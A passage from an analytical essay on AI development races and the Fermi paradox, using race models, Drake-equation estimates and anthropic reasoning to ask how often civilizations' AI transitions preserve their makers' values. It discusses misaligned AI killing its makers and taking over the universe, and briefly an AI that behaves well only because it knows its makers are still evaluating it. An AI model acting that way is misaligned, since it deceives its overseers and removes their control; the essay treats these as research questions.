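Many traits in the previous section mattered mostly because they affected whether makers would have to hurry. Models of technology races show how much harm hurrying can do and what reduces it. They assume little about the racers except that each prefers some outcomes to others, so they should apply about as well to reef-dwellers as to humans.

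### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

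A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, and the leader chooses caution s. The runner-up can overtake only by being less cautious than the leader by more than Δ. Its chance of success would then be at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

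s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses as much caution as it can without losing the race, which is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.05 between full rivals (e = 1), the leader's caution is 0.05, so 95% of such races end in disaster. In a species whose teams have an enmity of 0.1, the same lead raises the leader's caution to 0.5. The runner-up could win by lowering its own caution to 0.45, for an expected payoff of 0.45. But it can expect the same payoff, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by being less cautious.

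Enmity depends partly on how much the teams' values differ. Bensinger's computronium-loving aliens would have an enmity of 0, because any team's success would fill the universe with computronium. The northern and southern reef-dwellers, who each want their own songs to spread, would have an enmity closer to 1.

More teams make the race closer. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If there are n teams, the expected lead is

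μ / (n + 1)

When μ is less than e, the leader never reaches full caution, and the average chance of success is the expected lead divided by enmity. The table uses μ = 0.5 and accounts for the cap on caution where it applies.

| Teams | Expected lead | Success if enmity is 1 | Success if enmity is 0.5 | Success if enmity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 17% | 33% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 8% | 17% | 61% |
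| 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 9% | 42% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% | 5% | 24% |

Armstrong and colleagues sum up this part of their results as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". In their model, twenty friendly teams do better than two hostile ones.

If μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions, but if μ is close to zero, every team drops all its precautions. The value of μ depends mostly on the technology, so it is part of the common difficulty.

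In the model, a fully cautious team always succeeds, so the rest of the common difficulty is missing. If full caution works only a fraction *a* of the time, both of the runner-up's options are worth *a* times as much as before, so its choice does not change. The teams behave as before, and every success rate in the table is multiplied by *a*.

### One government, many states, loose colonies

In this model, a species with a single team has no one to race, so it can choose full caution and succeed with probability a. Unity therefore greatly improves its chances. Imagine 100 species, of which 25 have a world government that runs the only AI project, 50 have five hostile states each, and 25 consist of twenty loosely connected colonies with an enmity of 0.1. If full caution always works, about 35 of the 100 succeed, including all 25 united ones. If 50 species were united and the other two groups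 shrank in proportion, about 57 would succeed. If a were 60%, the total would be 21 with 25 united species and 34 with 50.

Given these numbers, the base rate depends more on how often species unite before they build AI, which nobody knows, than on anything that happens among divided species.

A world government could still contain several competing teams. Several of the companies now racing on Earth are in one country, whose government could in principle stop them. The outcome depends on whether someone can see all the projects and hold them to a common standard. Even a single team may fall short of full caution for reasons the model leaves out. Its leaders may have promised results by a certain date, or they may be wrong about which precautions work and have no rival to point out the mistake.

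The enmity between loose colonies is harder to estimate. It might be low, because another colony's success many light-years away changes little at home. But if the first superintelligence is likely to expand and take everyone's stars, the colonies have as much to fear from each other as neighboring states do, and their chance of success drops from 24% to 2%. Distance also makes agreements hard to check, since news of a violation could arrive years late.

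If each colony knows its own capability but not the others', Armstrong and colleagues' formula for private information puts success at 16% instead of 24%. A colony with a weak project then cuts its precautions in case the others are weak too. (Colonies so far apart that no AI from one could ever reach another would not be racing at all, and it would be reasonable to count them as separate transitions.)

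### Does competition produce technological species?

If species become technological by competing, most makers of AI will race to build it. The previous section's argument about successive contests suggests this, since many of those contests reward speed. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about reducing suffering, gives a related reason to expect little control over the pace of development. In *Thoughts on AI pause* and the essays published with it, he points out that human technology has mostly advanced without an overall plan, because people kept wanting faster computers and cheaper energy. He expects the same of any society where everyday demands drive development.

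However, a united species could have just as much everyday demand for things like cheaper energy as one divided by rivalry, and its single government could still hold back one dangerous technology while the rest moved ahead.

Technology also depends on cooperation. In a collection of essays that begins with *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding traces the gap between humans and chimpanzees to language, a strong tendency to learn from others, and extensive cooperation within groups. Lone geniuses who hid their discoveries from one another would never develop computers. But humans cooperate mainly with their own group, and groups that cooperate well can be formidable enemies. The human case therefore supports a mixture of cooperation within groups and rivalry between them.

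The base rate depends on how much rivalry remains when AI arrives. A species could fight for ten thousand years, unite, and build AI a century later, in which case its history of competition would have led to the technology without causing a race to build it.

Racers may also be overrepresented among AI transitions because a species that isn't racing can decide never to build superintelligence, which takes it out of the count. Suppose 500 species race and 95% of them build it, while 500 don't race and 60% of them build it. Racers are then half of the species but 61% of the transitions. With the success rates from the first section's example, 10% for racers and 55% for the others, the base rate is 27%. It would be 32.5% if both kinds were equally likely to build superintelligence.

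### Newer models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single, fixed choice. Real teams can watch each other and respond, which sometimes makes restraint possible without any government. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

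The outcome depends on how large that risk is compared with what a firm gains by advancing. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing its behavior alone, but lasting joint restraint is not. If the risk is high, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so of two species with the same technology and incentives, one could show restraint while the other races because the first started with more trust.

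This result should make a pessimist about alignment slightly more optimistic about makers, because rivals have more reason to slow down together when the problem is harder. But the model assumes that firms know how large the risk is. The reef engineers didn't know, because their AI behaved well while it was weak. A species facing a severe but hidden danger would race, just as it would if the danger were small.

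Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety research favors restraint but does not guarantee an end to a race. At some levels of risk, firms can still get stuck racing even when safety advances almost as fast as they do.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate the harm done by a race between three AI labs. The model covers a takeoff that starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%. Gan chose the rule to serve the labs' joint interests, so on these assumptions racing leaves the labs worse off, even without counting its effects on anyone else.

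The three labs race because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main case, removing the contest for the prize before the other incentive closes over 90% of the gap in risk. Slowing one lab achieves much less than slowing all three, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If all three labs must raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25% but can still race, the risk falls only to about 54%.

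These figures are much less certain than they look. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not that one will happen. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the assumed level of research an equilibrium.

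*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or accept a moratorium. The size of the winner's advantage stands in for enmity. Racing carries a 15% safety penalty but improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how predictable the technology is. For two equal countries, the formula gives a lone racer an 82% chance of winning if the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only 54% if it is 1. Makers who have little idea which approach will work therefore have less reason to sacrifice safety.

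### What the teams know about each other

The models' results on openness seem to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. Two full rivals with μ = 0.5 succeed 25% of the time if neither knows its own or the other's capability, but only 17% of the time if each knows both capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, and Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately.

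The disagreement comes from differences in how teams can use what they learn. In the one-shot race, a runner-up that sees the leader is close can respond only by cutting its precautions. When teams can respond over time, a firm that sees a rival speed up can do the same, so firms have less reason to speed up in the first place. Publishing findings gives rivals the discoveries themselves, so no team can get ahead.

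A species whose members cannot keep secrets would meet Gan's condition by nature. If the reef-dwellers sang every discovery aloud and every reef could hear, no team would gain by discovering things faster. But in Gan's model, labs choose only their speed, and their safety effort is fixed. If teams could also skip precautions at the last step, then in Armstrong and colleagues' model they would take none, because equally capable teams have no lead. Openness would then protect the reef-dwellers only if they could also hear what precautions each team took.

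### Evidence from the human race

None of these models includes fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Those who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Early habits and the opponent's behavior also mattered, so the volunteers' general taste for risk did not fully explain their choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that falls far behind poses no threat, and the leader can be careful. If other species share the human reaction to losing, a large lead protects them less than it does in the model. But the reaction might be peculiar to humans, and a laboratory game has much lower stakes than a real race.

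Earth's AI race is a real but unfinished example. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary. The signatories say that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). American labs and officials also fear losing the lead to China. Development is speeding up, partly because AI now does much of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models write more than 80% of its code. In September six leading companies signed an accord with the White House on safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it does not limit the speed of development.

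Humans have reached the threshold of AI, and many of the people developing it wish everyone would go slower. This is some evidence that races are common among civilizations, and that racers can recognize the problem in time to do something about it.

### What extra time is worth

A species can develop AI slowly despite a race, if the research is hard, or quickly without one, if its members are impatient. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would both shorten the time for work on alignment and make it harder for the rivals to cooperate on safety research. Slower development would leave more time for alignment work but would not make it easier for rivals to cooperate.

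Extra time also helps only if makers use it to learn something useful. The slower labs in Gan's model do well because safety knowledge builds up every month, and a year's worth cuts all later danger by about 64%. If the labs learned nothing, and the danger came from having capable systems around, slower development would only expose them to it for longer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more generally in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if the yearly danger depends only on a civilization's level of technology, moving faster through the dangerous levels lowers the total risk, and staying at one is eventually fatal. A steady risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving ten thousand. In a revised version (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may well be high.

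They also give an opposite example, in which slower growth is safer. Suppose technology raises the danger but safety improves as time passes, so that the yearly danger is the technology level divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 0.5, the danger adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

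Whether makers should hurry therefore depends on what alignment research needs to progress. Proofs and philosophy may need mostly time, while tests need an AI to experiment on. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects the fastest safety progress to come once makers have the finished system but have not yet released it. They might then learn a great deal within weeks or months, and keep learning quickly for about another year. He therefore favors building the system quickly and releasing it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His analysis takes the standpoint of people alive today, who will die of other causes if they wait too long, so a species that cared only about preserving its values should wait longer than he recommends.

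If he is right about when the learning happens, a species that develops AI over five centuries and races through the final year could do worse than one that hurries and then pauses. Only a team with a comfortable lead can pause without being overtaken, so the lead at the end would matter more than the average pace. However, the makers may learn little from the finished system if it behaves well only because it knows they are still deciding what to do with it.

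### How slowness can backfire

Slow development can bring in more rivals, because laggards have time to catch up and newcomers have time to start. If a delay turns a race between two hostile teams into a race between five, the chance of success falls from 17% to 8% in the table above. To offset this, research during the delay would have to double *a*, the chance that full caution works, which is impossible if *a* was already above 50%.

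A common objection to slowing AI development is that only careful people would slow down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* recounts the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in which progress slows mainly in the United States and people elsewhere determine whether the world survives and whose values shape the future. The base rate of value preservation does not depend on whose values are preserved, so a partial slowdown would lower it only if the teams that continue are less careful or less competent than those that stop.

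Computing power can also keep growing while makers wait for a key discovery. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, and whoever then made the discovery could immediately apply it on an enormous scale. Progress might be too sudden for anyone to learn from weaker systems first. This would not happen to a species that also stopped building computers, or one whose discoveries came slowly because its hardware improved slowly.

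Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many other drawbacks, which come from the way a pause works. Work may move to less scrupulous groups, parties to a treaty may cheat, and enforcement may require surveillance that continues after it has served its purpose. A pause that comes too early may also look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

Finally, a species that develops AI slowly may never complete the transition. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft mainly about how humanity should relate to powerful beings elsewhere, compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures. In the other, world leaders ban all advanced AI. He thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, because the agencies and attitudes that support it could grow stronger while it lasts, whereas the lone developer's competitors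 would eventually catch up. A slow species also has more time to collapse, or to fall under a regime that uses weaker AI to suppress dissent permanently.

Collapse and permanent bans leave the base rate alone but lower the rate among all technological species, as these invented numbers show.

| Pace | Species that reach an AI transition | Base rate | Rate among all technological species |
|---|---|---|---|
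| Fast | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Slow | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Very slow | 20% | 70% | 14% |

In this model, the share of transitions to AI that preserve their makers' values keeps rising as development slows, down to the slowest pace, but a technological species has the best chance of a good outcome at the middle pace.

### Is slower better on balance?

In an appendix to the 2024 draft, Bostrom tentatively concludes that it is unclear how the timing of development affects the character of the resulting superintelligence. Makers who develop it later might be more likely to have solved the alignment problem, but an earlier start might be more gradual because less computing power would have accumulated. He does not say which effect is larger.

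The case for slowness looks a little stronger than that, at least for alignment, because extra time helps almost any research program, while computing power piles up only if hardware advances faster than discoveries. A slower species could also compare several paths before taking one. This matters because the first systems shape the ones that follow, and the possible outcomes are more varied than success or failure. AI Impacts argues that people who put speed before care are asking for "the first future to which there is a path".

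Vinding writes that AI could come to dominate a civilization over many decades or even centuries, and that the transition may well be more likely to succeed if it is that slow. He presents this as a possibility that people who focus on sudden change have neglected, and does not claim to have shown it. He also doubts that humanity's own transition will be sudden. That is harder to believe after 2026, but other species could still make the transition slowly.

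Yet Vinding also thinks it highly uncertain whether any realistic AI pause would do good overall. The two views are compatible, because a pause forces a fast species to slow down, which leads to cheating, secret projects and surveillance. A species that is slow because its chips are hard to make, or because its members see no reason to hurry, avoids these problems. The base rate is an average over species as they are, so arguments against an AI pause on Earth are only weak evidence about whether naturally slow species do better.

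Slow transitions are also risky because, as Vinding notes, a civilization's values can become locked in gradually. Suppose the reef-dwellers hand over one nursery to AI every few years for three centuries. The AI in each is slightly better at producing recordings than at teaching children, and each brood grows up thinking that the amount of singing it hears is normal. The transition might fail without anyone being able to see the failure in any particular year.

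## What the silent sky and selection effects can show

Biology and models of AI races can only suggest how AI transitions tend to end. If some ended long ago in our part of the universe, astronomers might be able to see the results. An expanding civilization would take over stars and give off waste heat, but astronomers have found no sign of one.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where all the aliens were. His question is now known as the Fermi paradox: aliens seem to have had plenty of time and room to spread, yet we see none. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, estimates how long they would need if they used self-replicating probes, which would land on a planet or asteroid, mine it to make copies of themselves, and send the copies to other stars. Such probes could reach every planet in our galaxy within a couple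 of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or might need 20 million at a hundredth. Both times are short compared with the billions of years by which many stars are older than the Sun.

Even if most civilizations prefer to stay at home, a single one that spreads would be enough to reach us. A civilization that stayed at home for fifty thousand years and then began to spread would still have had ample time to get here.

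In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson concluded that something must prevent nearly all dead matter from ever giving rise to expanding, lasting life. This Great Filter could be one very improbable step or several. It could lie behind us, for example at the origin of life, or ahead of us, as a disaster that strikes almost every civilization at our stage.

Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, gives a sense of the filter's size. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so the odds for each star are presumably worse than one in 10²⁰. If a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, is still ahead of us, we have yet to pass a barrier of more than 10², and our chance of ever spreading between the stars would be less than 1%.

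### Garrett's proposal that AI is the filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends almost every technological civilization before it can settle a second planet. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on data and computation, while energy, materials and biology hold back space travel. A species confined to one planet has no refuge if its AI goes wrong. Garrett therefore puts L, the typical lifetime of a civilization that can communicate by radio, at 100 to 200 years.

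He then turns to the Drake equation. He takes the astronomical factors to multiply to about 0.1 a year. For the fractions of planets that develop life, intelligence and technology, he adopts an optimistic combined value of 0.1. The number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy at any time is then

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

which gives one or two. With so few, it is no surprise that radio searches have found nothing.

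Garrett notes that biologists suggest figures many orders of magnitude lower than the optimistic value. At those figures, the galaxy would be silent even if every civilization lasted a billion years. The radio silence is therefore as consistent with life being rare as with civilizations being short-lived.

Garrett's own numbers also mean that the filter would have to stop nearly every civilization. They imply one new technological civilization per century, or about 50 million in five billion years. If one in a million of them had led to something that spread between the stars, our galaxy alone would have had 50 expanding civilizations. Bostrom similarly argues that asteroids are poor candidates for the filter because some civilizations would escape them by luck, but he lists superintelligence with destructive goals among the dangers that might qualify.

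Some of the disasters Garrett describes are not failed AI transitions. He suggests that weapons controlled by AI could start a nuclear war before anyone builds superintelligence. A species that died this way would have dropped out of the chain described in the first section before reaching a transition, so it would not affect the base rate.

### A successor would be visible too

The other disaster Garrett describes is a superintelligence that kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. He explains why it might do this, but not why it would then die out itself. He even says a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spread through the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that we should then be able to see what the machines are doing.

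Hanson had made this objection years earlier, in a remark that Gregory Lewis quotes in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI", another name for misaligned AI). Hanson wrote that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." The AI researcher Katja Grace reasons the same way in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (SIA is a rule explained below). An AI that goes on to reshape the reachable universe has passed the whole Great Filter, whatever happened to its makers.

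A likelihood ratio makes this more exact. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and a ratio of 1 means that the observation favors neither. Suppose that successful transitions lead to visible expansion with probability x, and failed ones with probability y. If the base rate is q, the chance that a random transition leads to visible expansion is

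E = q × x + (1 − q) × y

If x and y are equal, q drops out, and a silent sky is equally likely whether the base rate is high or low.

Now suppose that half of the successes expand but 90% of the failures do. A single transition would stay invisible 37% of the time if the base rate of success were 2/3, and 23% of the time if it were 1/3, so one invisible transition favors the higher rate by about 1.6 to 1. Ten would favor it by about 92 to 1, which would be strong evidence if we knew that ten transitions had taken place nearby.

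We don't know of any alien transitions to AI. Suppose there is an even chance that ten have happened nearby or that none have. Even at the higher base rate, the chance that all ten would stay invisible is less than 1 in 20,000, so if we see nothing, there were almost certainly none. When we count both possibilities, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.00004. A silent sky is therefore good evidence that few transitions have happened within view, but almost no evidence about how transitions turn out.

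### When success and failure would look different

The ratio could move away from 1 if one outcome were always visible and the other never was. An AI might destroy its makers and then not expand, perhaps because it cared only about keeping its reward signal at maximum or because it could not maintain the factories it depended on. If every failure ended like this and every success expanded, a galaxy with many transitions could be silent only if nearly all of them failed.

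Someone might think the base rate is equally likely to be one half or practically zero, and that nearby transitions are equally likely to be common or absent. They might also give a 10% chance that failed AIs always stop and successful ones always spread, and otherwise expect that both usually spread. The silent sky then rules out every case in which transitions are common except the one in which the base rate is practically zero and failed AIs always stop. That case had a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5%, compared with 50% for no nearby transitions. The probability that the base rate is practically zero therefore rises from 50% to 27.5/52.5, or about 52%.

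Value-preserving civilizations might instead be the quiet ones. The reef-dwellers could be content with one ocean, while the AI that wanted recordings would fill other planets with loudspeakers. If that pattern were general, the same calculation would slightly favor a base rate near one. A person who found both patterns equally plausible would barely change their estimate.

It also seems unlikely that every civilization whose AI keeps its makers' values would stay quiet. Bostrom points out that most resources are in space, and a civilization can use them for whatever it values, including temples and supercomputers. Makers who want nothing from other stars may still want their AI to guard against neighbors who do.

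Many explanations for the silence apply whether or not AIs preserve their makers' values. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) sets out the aestivation hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilizations are dormant until the universe cools, because computing will then take less energy. An AI that had killed its makers would have the same reason to wait if its goal required a lot of computing.

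In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) describes Sergey Popov's proposal that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI may see no point in spreading through the galaxy for prestige or romance. If rationality alone is enough to keep an AI at home, it should do so whether or not the AI is aligned, so a silent sky would not show whether AIs usually keep their makers' values.

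Ivliev thinks it is rational for a civilization to send out at least some probes, to watch for danger and to keep copies of what it values, because they need so little energy. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light needs 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometer near Earth in nine hours. He expects expansion to be quiet, with small machines and little waste heat. If so, telescopes could miss it, but he thinks some traces should still have turned up in or near the solar system if any such civilization had arisen within reach.

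An old civilization might also be policing the others. One commenter on Lewis's post imagines outposts buried on every planet, ready to destroy any species that starts to consume the galaxy. The silence would then be due to one civilization's preferences, and we could not use it to estimate how often the others' transitions to AI had preserved their makers' values.

Garrett has since offered a second explanation in *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett 2025). In this model, a civilization is detectable only while its technology is within the range our instruments can pick up. If the upper end of that range is a million times the lower end, crossing it takes about 20 doublings. A civilization whose technology doubles every five years is visible for about a century, and one whose technology doubles every year is visible for about 20 years. Civilizations could then be common and long-lived without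 our noticing them. The model works poorly for huge structures around stars. Garrett thinks these could last for millions of years and recommends looking for them.

In Garrett's first paper, nearly every civilization dies out early, while in the second they may last for eons. Both are consistent with our failure to detect any, as we would expect if the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Which civilizations end up with the most space

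Expansion matters more for the resource-weighted base rate, because a civilization that does not expand adds almost nothing to it. Jim Buhler argues in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* that some values lead to more expansion than others, and that we should expect the civilizations with the most resources to hold these "grabbier" values.

Suppose there are 300 transitions and the base rate is 2/3. Half of the 200 successes expand, which makes 100 expanding civilizations that kept their makers' values. Of the 100 failures, 90% expand, which makes 90 that did not. The share of successes among expanders is

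100 / (100 + 90) ≈ 53%

Now let the failures spread 10% faster. A civilization that expands in every direction fills a sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of its speed, and 1.1³ is about 1.33. Each failure ends up with a third more space than each success, and the resource-weighted base rate is

100 / (100 + 90 × 1.33) ≈ 45%

Two-thirds of the transitions end up accounting for less than half of the universe. Other combinations show that this result depends more on the assumed rates of expansion than on the difference in speed.

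| Successes that expand | Failures that expand | Resource-weighted base rate at equal speed | If failures spread 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 78% | 73% |
| 50% | 90% | 53% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 14% |

There is a reasonable argument for the third row. Will Aldred, whose comment on Buhler's post was quoted earlier, calls the switch to AI a "potentially important curveball", because a misaligned AI's goals could be almost anything. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so most such AIs would have a reason to expand, but their makers may have scruples about disturbing other worlds.

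But scruples need not slow a civilization down much. Buhler discusses the objection that agents with very different values would all colonize space first, to avoid losing it to others, and decide afterwards what to do with it. Carl Shulman, for example, has argued that agents who want as many rich, happy lives as possible would expand nearly as readily as agents who want only to expand. A civilization also loses little space by waiting, unless a rival is close. If an expansion lasts five billion years, starting a million years late reduces the final volume by about 0.06%.

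The speed advantage is doubtful too. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2020) assumes in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that all expanding civilizations travel at about the same speed, because they face nearly the same practical limit. Another commenter on Buhler's post calls selection between civilizations "extremely weak". All this suggests a figure closer to the 67% in the first row than to the 45% in the third, although nobody has evidence about how many successes choose to stay home.

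Buhler thinks selection within a civilization could be much stronger, unless an AI fixes the civilization's values early. The settlers at the edge of an expanding civilization are descended from those who moved on fastest. Suppose the reef AI does whatever living reef-dwellers ask, and some of them care a little less about songs and a little more about new reefs. A thousand stars away, the settlers might all be the kind who care more about new reefs, and they might have forgotten the songs. The transition would have succeeded at first, but most of the civilization's resources would end up serving other values. This would still count as preservation if the original makers would have accepted how the change happened.

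### Living before the transition

The fact that no misaligned AI has wiped out humanity is not evidence that transitions usually go well, because every species lives through a period before its transition, including those that will fail. Reef-dwellers wondering about their future before building the nursery AI would be alive whether 5% or 95% of transitions went well.

Olson points out that a species like ours can appear only in a region that no expanding civilization has already taken. If such civilizations had been common for billions of years, our galaxy would probably be full. Our existence here therefore suggests that they have been uncommon, but it doesn't show how often AIs keep their makers' values, because an aligned AI would have taken the space just as a misaligned one would.

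Very fast expansion would also explain why we see nobody coming. To be visible, an expanding civilization must have started close enough for its light to have reached us, but too far away for its probes to have done so. If the probes travel at speed v and light at speed c, the share of the region within reach of light that meets the second condition is

1 − v³/c³

This is 87.5% at 50% of the speed of light, 27% at 90% and 3% at 99%. Using one of the two rules below, Olson derives the same expression for the probability that we can see at least one expanding civilization.

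Fast expansion explains why we see no civilization approaching, but it doesn't seem to explain why none has arrived. In the discussion under Lewis's post, some readers concluded that fast expansion solves the Fermi paradox. Another replied, rightly, it seems, that if life were common and expansion fast, the universe would have filled up early. Most species that saw an empty sky would then have lived long before us.

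### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the actual observers in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, which favors theories that predict more observers in our situation.

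In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) apply SIA to E, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. If E is low, expanding civilizations take up less space, so many species can reach our stage. If we are very uncertain how often such species arise, they find, we should divide the prior probability of each value of E by E and then rescale. Someone who initially thought E was equally likely to be 10% or 90% would end up 90% confident that it is 10%.

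This makes expansion less likely in our future, whoever directs it. Grace likewise concludes that SIA lowers the chance of spreading through space "horribly" as well as peacefully. Her title therefore refers to the likelihood of an AI takeover of the universe, not the likelihood that AI will be aligned.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) changes the estimated base rate of success only if successes and failures expand at different rates. If 50% of successes and 90% of failures expand, then E, the share of all civilizations that expand, is 63% with a base rate of 2/3 and 77% with a base rate of 1/3. Someone who started with even odds on those two base rates would, under SIA, raise the probability of the higher one to 55%.

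Under SSA, the answer depends on who belongs to the reference class. Suppose each species has 100 billion members before its transition, and a success adds 100 trillion while a failure adds none. If only the makers' own kind count, those living before a transition are 0.15% of all observers when the base rate is 2/3, and 0.30% when it is 1/3. We live before a transition, so we should think the lower base rate is twice as likely as the higher one. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that we are probably not among the first of an enormous number of people. If AI minds also count, and failures produce as many minds as successes, the share is the same at both base rates, so our position favors neither.

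| Rule and assumptions | Probability that the base rate is 2/3 and not 1/3, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| SIA, successes and failures expand equally often | 50% |
| SIA, 50% of successes and 90% of failures expand | 55% |
| SIA, 90% of successes and 50% of failures expand | 45% |
| SSA, only the makers' kind count | 33% |
| SSA, AI minds count and are equally numerous either way | 50% |

The 33% is the largest change in the table, but it depends on the least secure assumption, the choice of reference class. There is no agreed way to make that choice, and it can reverse the conclusion. Grace notes that if AIs are in the class, SSA makes an AI takeover of the universe very unlikely, because it would create so many observers that our early position would be strange. If AIs are not in the class, a takeover that ended humanity would make our position ordinary, so SSA makes such a takeover more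 likely.

SIA avoids this problem, but it is easy to misapply. Minds in the far future make a difference only if some of them have the same evidence as we do, as they might if they lived in simulations of history. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that SIA supports the aestivation hypothesis, because civilizations that save their energy could eventually create far more observers. But in Olson and Ord's derivation, the total number of observers cancels out once we account for our being in a young civilization in empty space.

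Olson and Ord's lowered estimate of E should rise back toward its starting value if humanity survives long enough to gain the technology for expansion, because humanity will then have passed the dangers that SIA had made seem likely. The estimate should rise even if the survivor is an AI that has discarded everything humans valued.

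## What a base rate would mean for human survival and for alignment work

If humanity died out, another civilization could settle the stars that humans might have settled. How much that would make up for the loss depends partly on the base rate, because the settlers could be misaligned AIs.

### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025), the series of posts behind the 90% guess mentioned earlier, combines the claims that other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources humanity would otherwise have used, and that they would get about as much value out of each unit as humanity would. If both are right, it makes little difference to the universe as a whole whether Earth ever produces an expanding civilization. The argument is for people who care about the very long run and do not favor their own species.

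The figure for the first claim comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, in which Tristan Cook (2022) simulated how often civilizations arise and how they spread. One of Cook's graphs shows the share of humanity's resources that nobody else would take if humanity were absent. In *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché measured areas on an image of that graph and got an average of 16%, which leaves 84% for others. In an earlier and more conservative model by Lukas Finnveden, others would take 64%.

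Both figures depend on which decision theory is used. Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes, while evidential decision theory judges it by everything the act is evidence for, including what similar agents elsewhere will do. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of you, and they will decide whatever you decide. Riché assumes a very weak evidential theory, which is causal decision theory plus the assumption that you control your exact copies.

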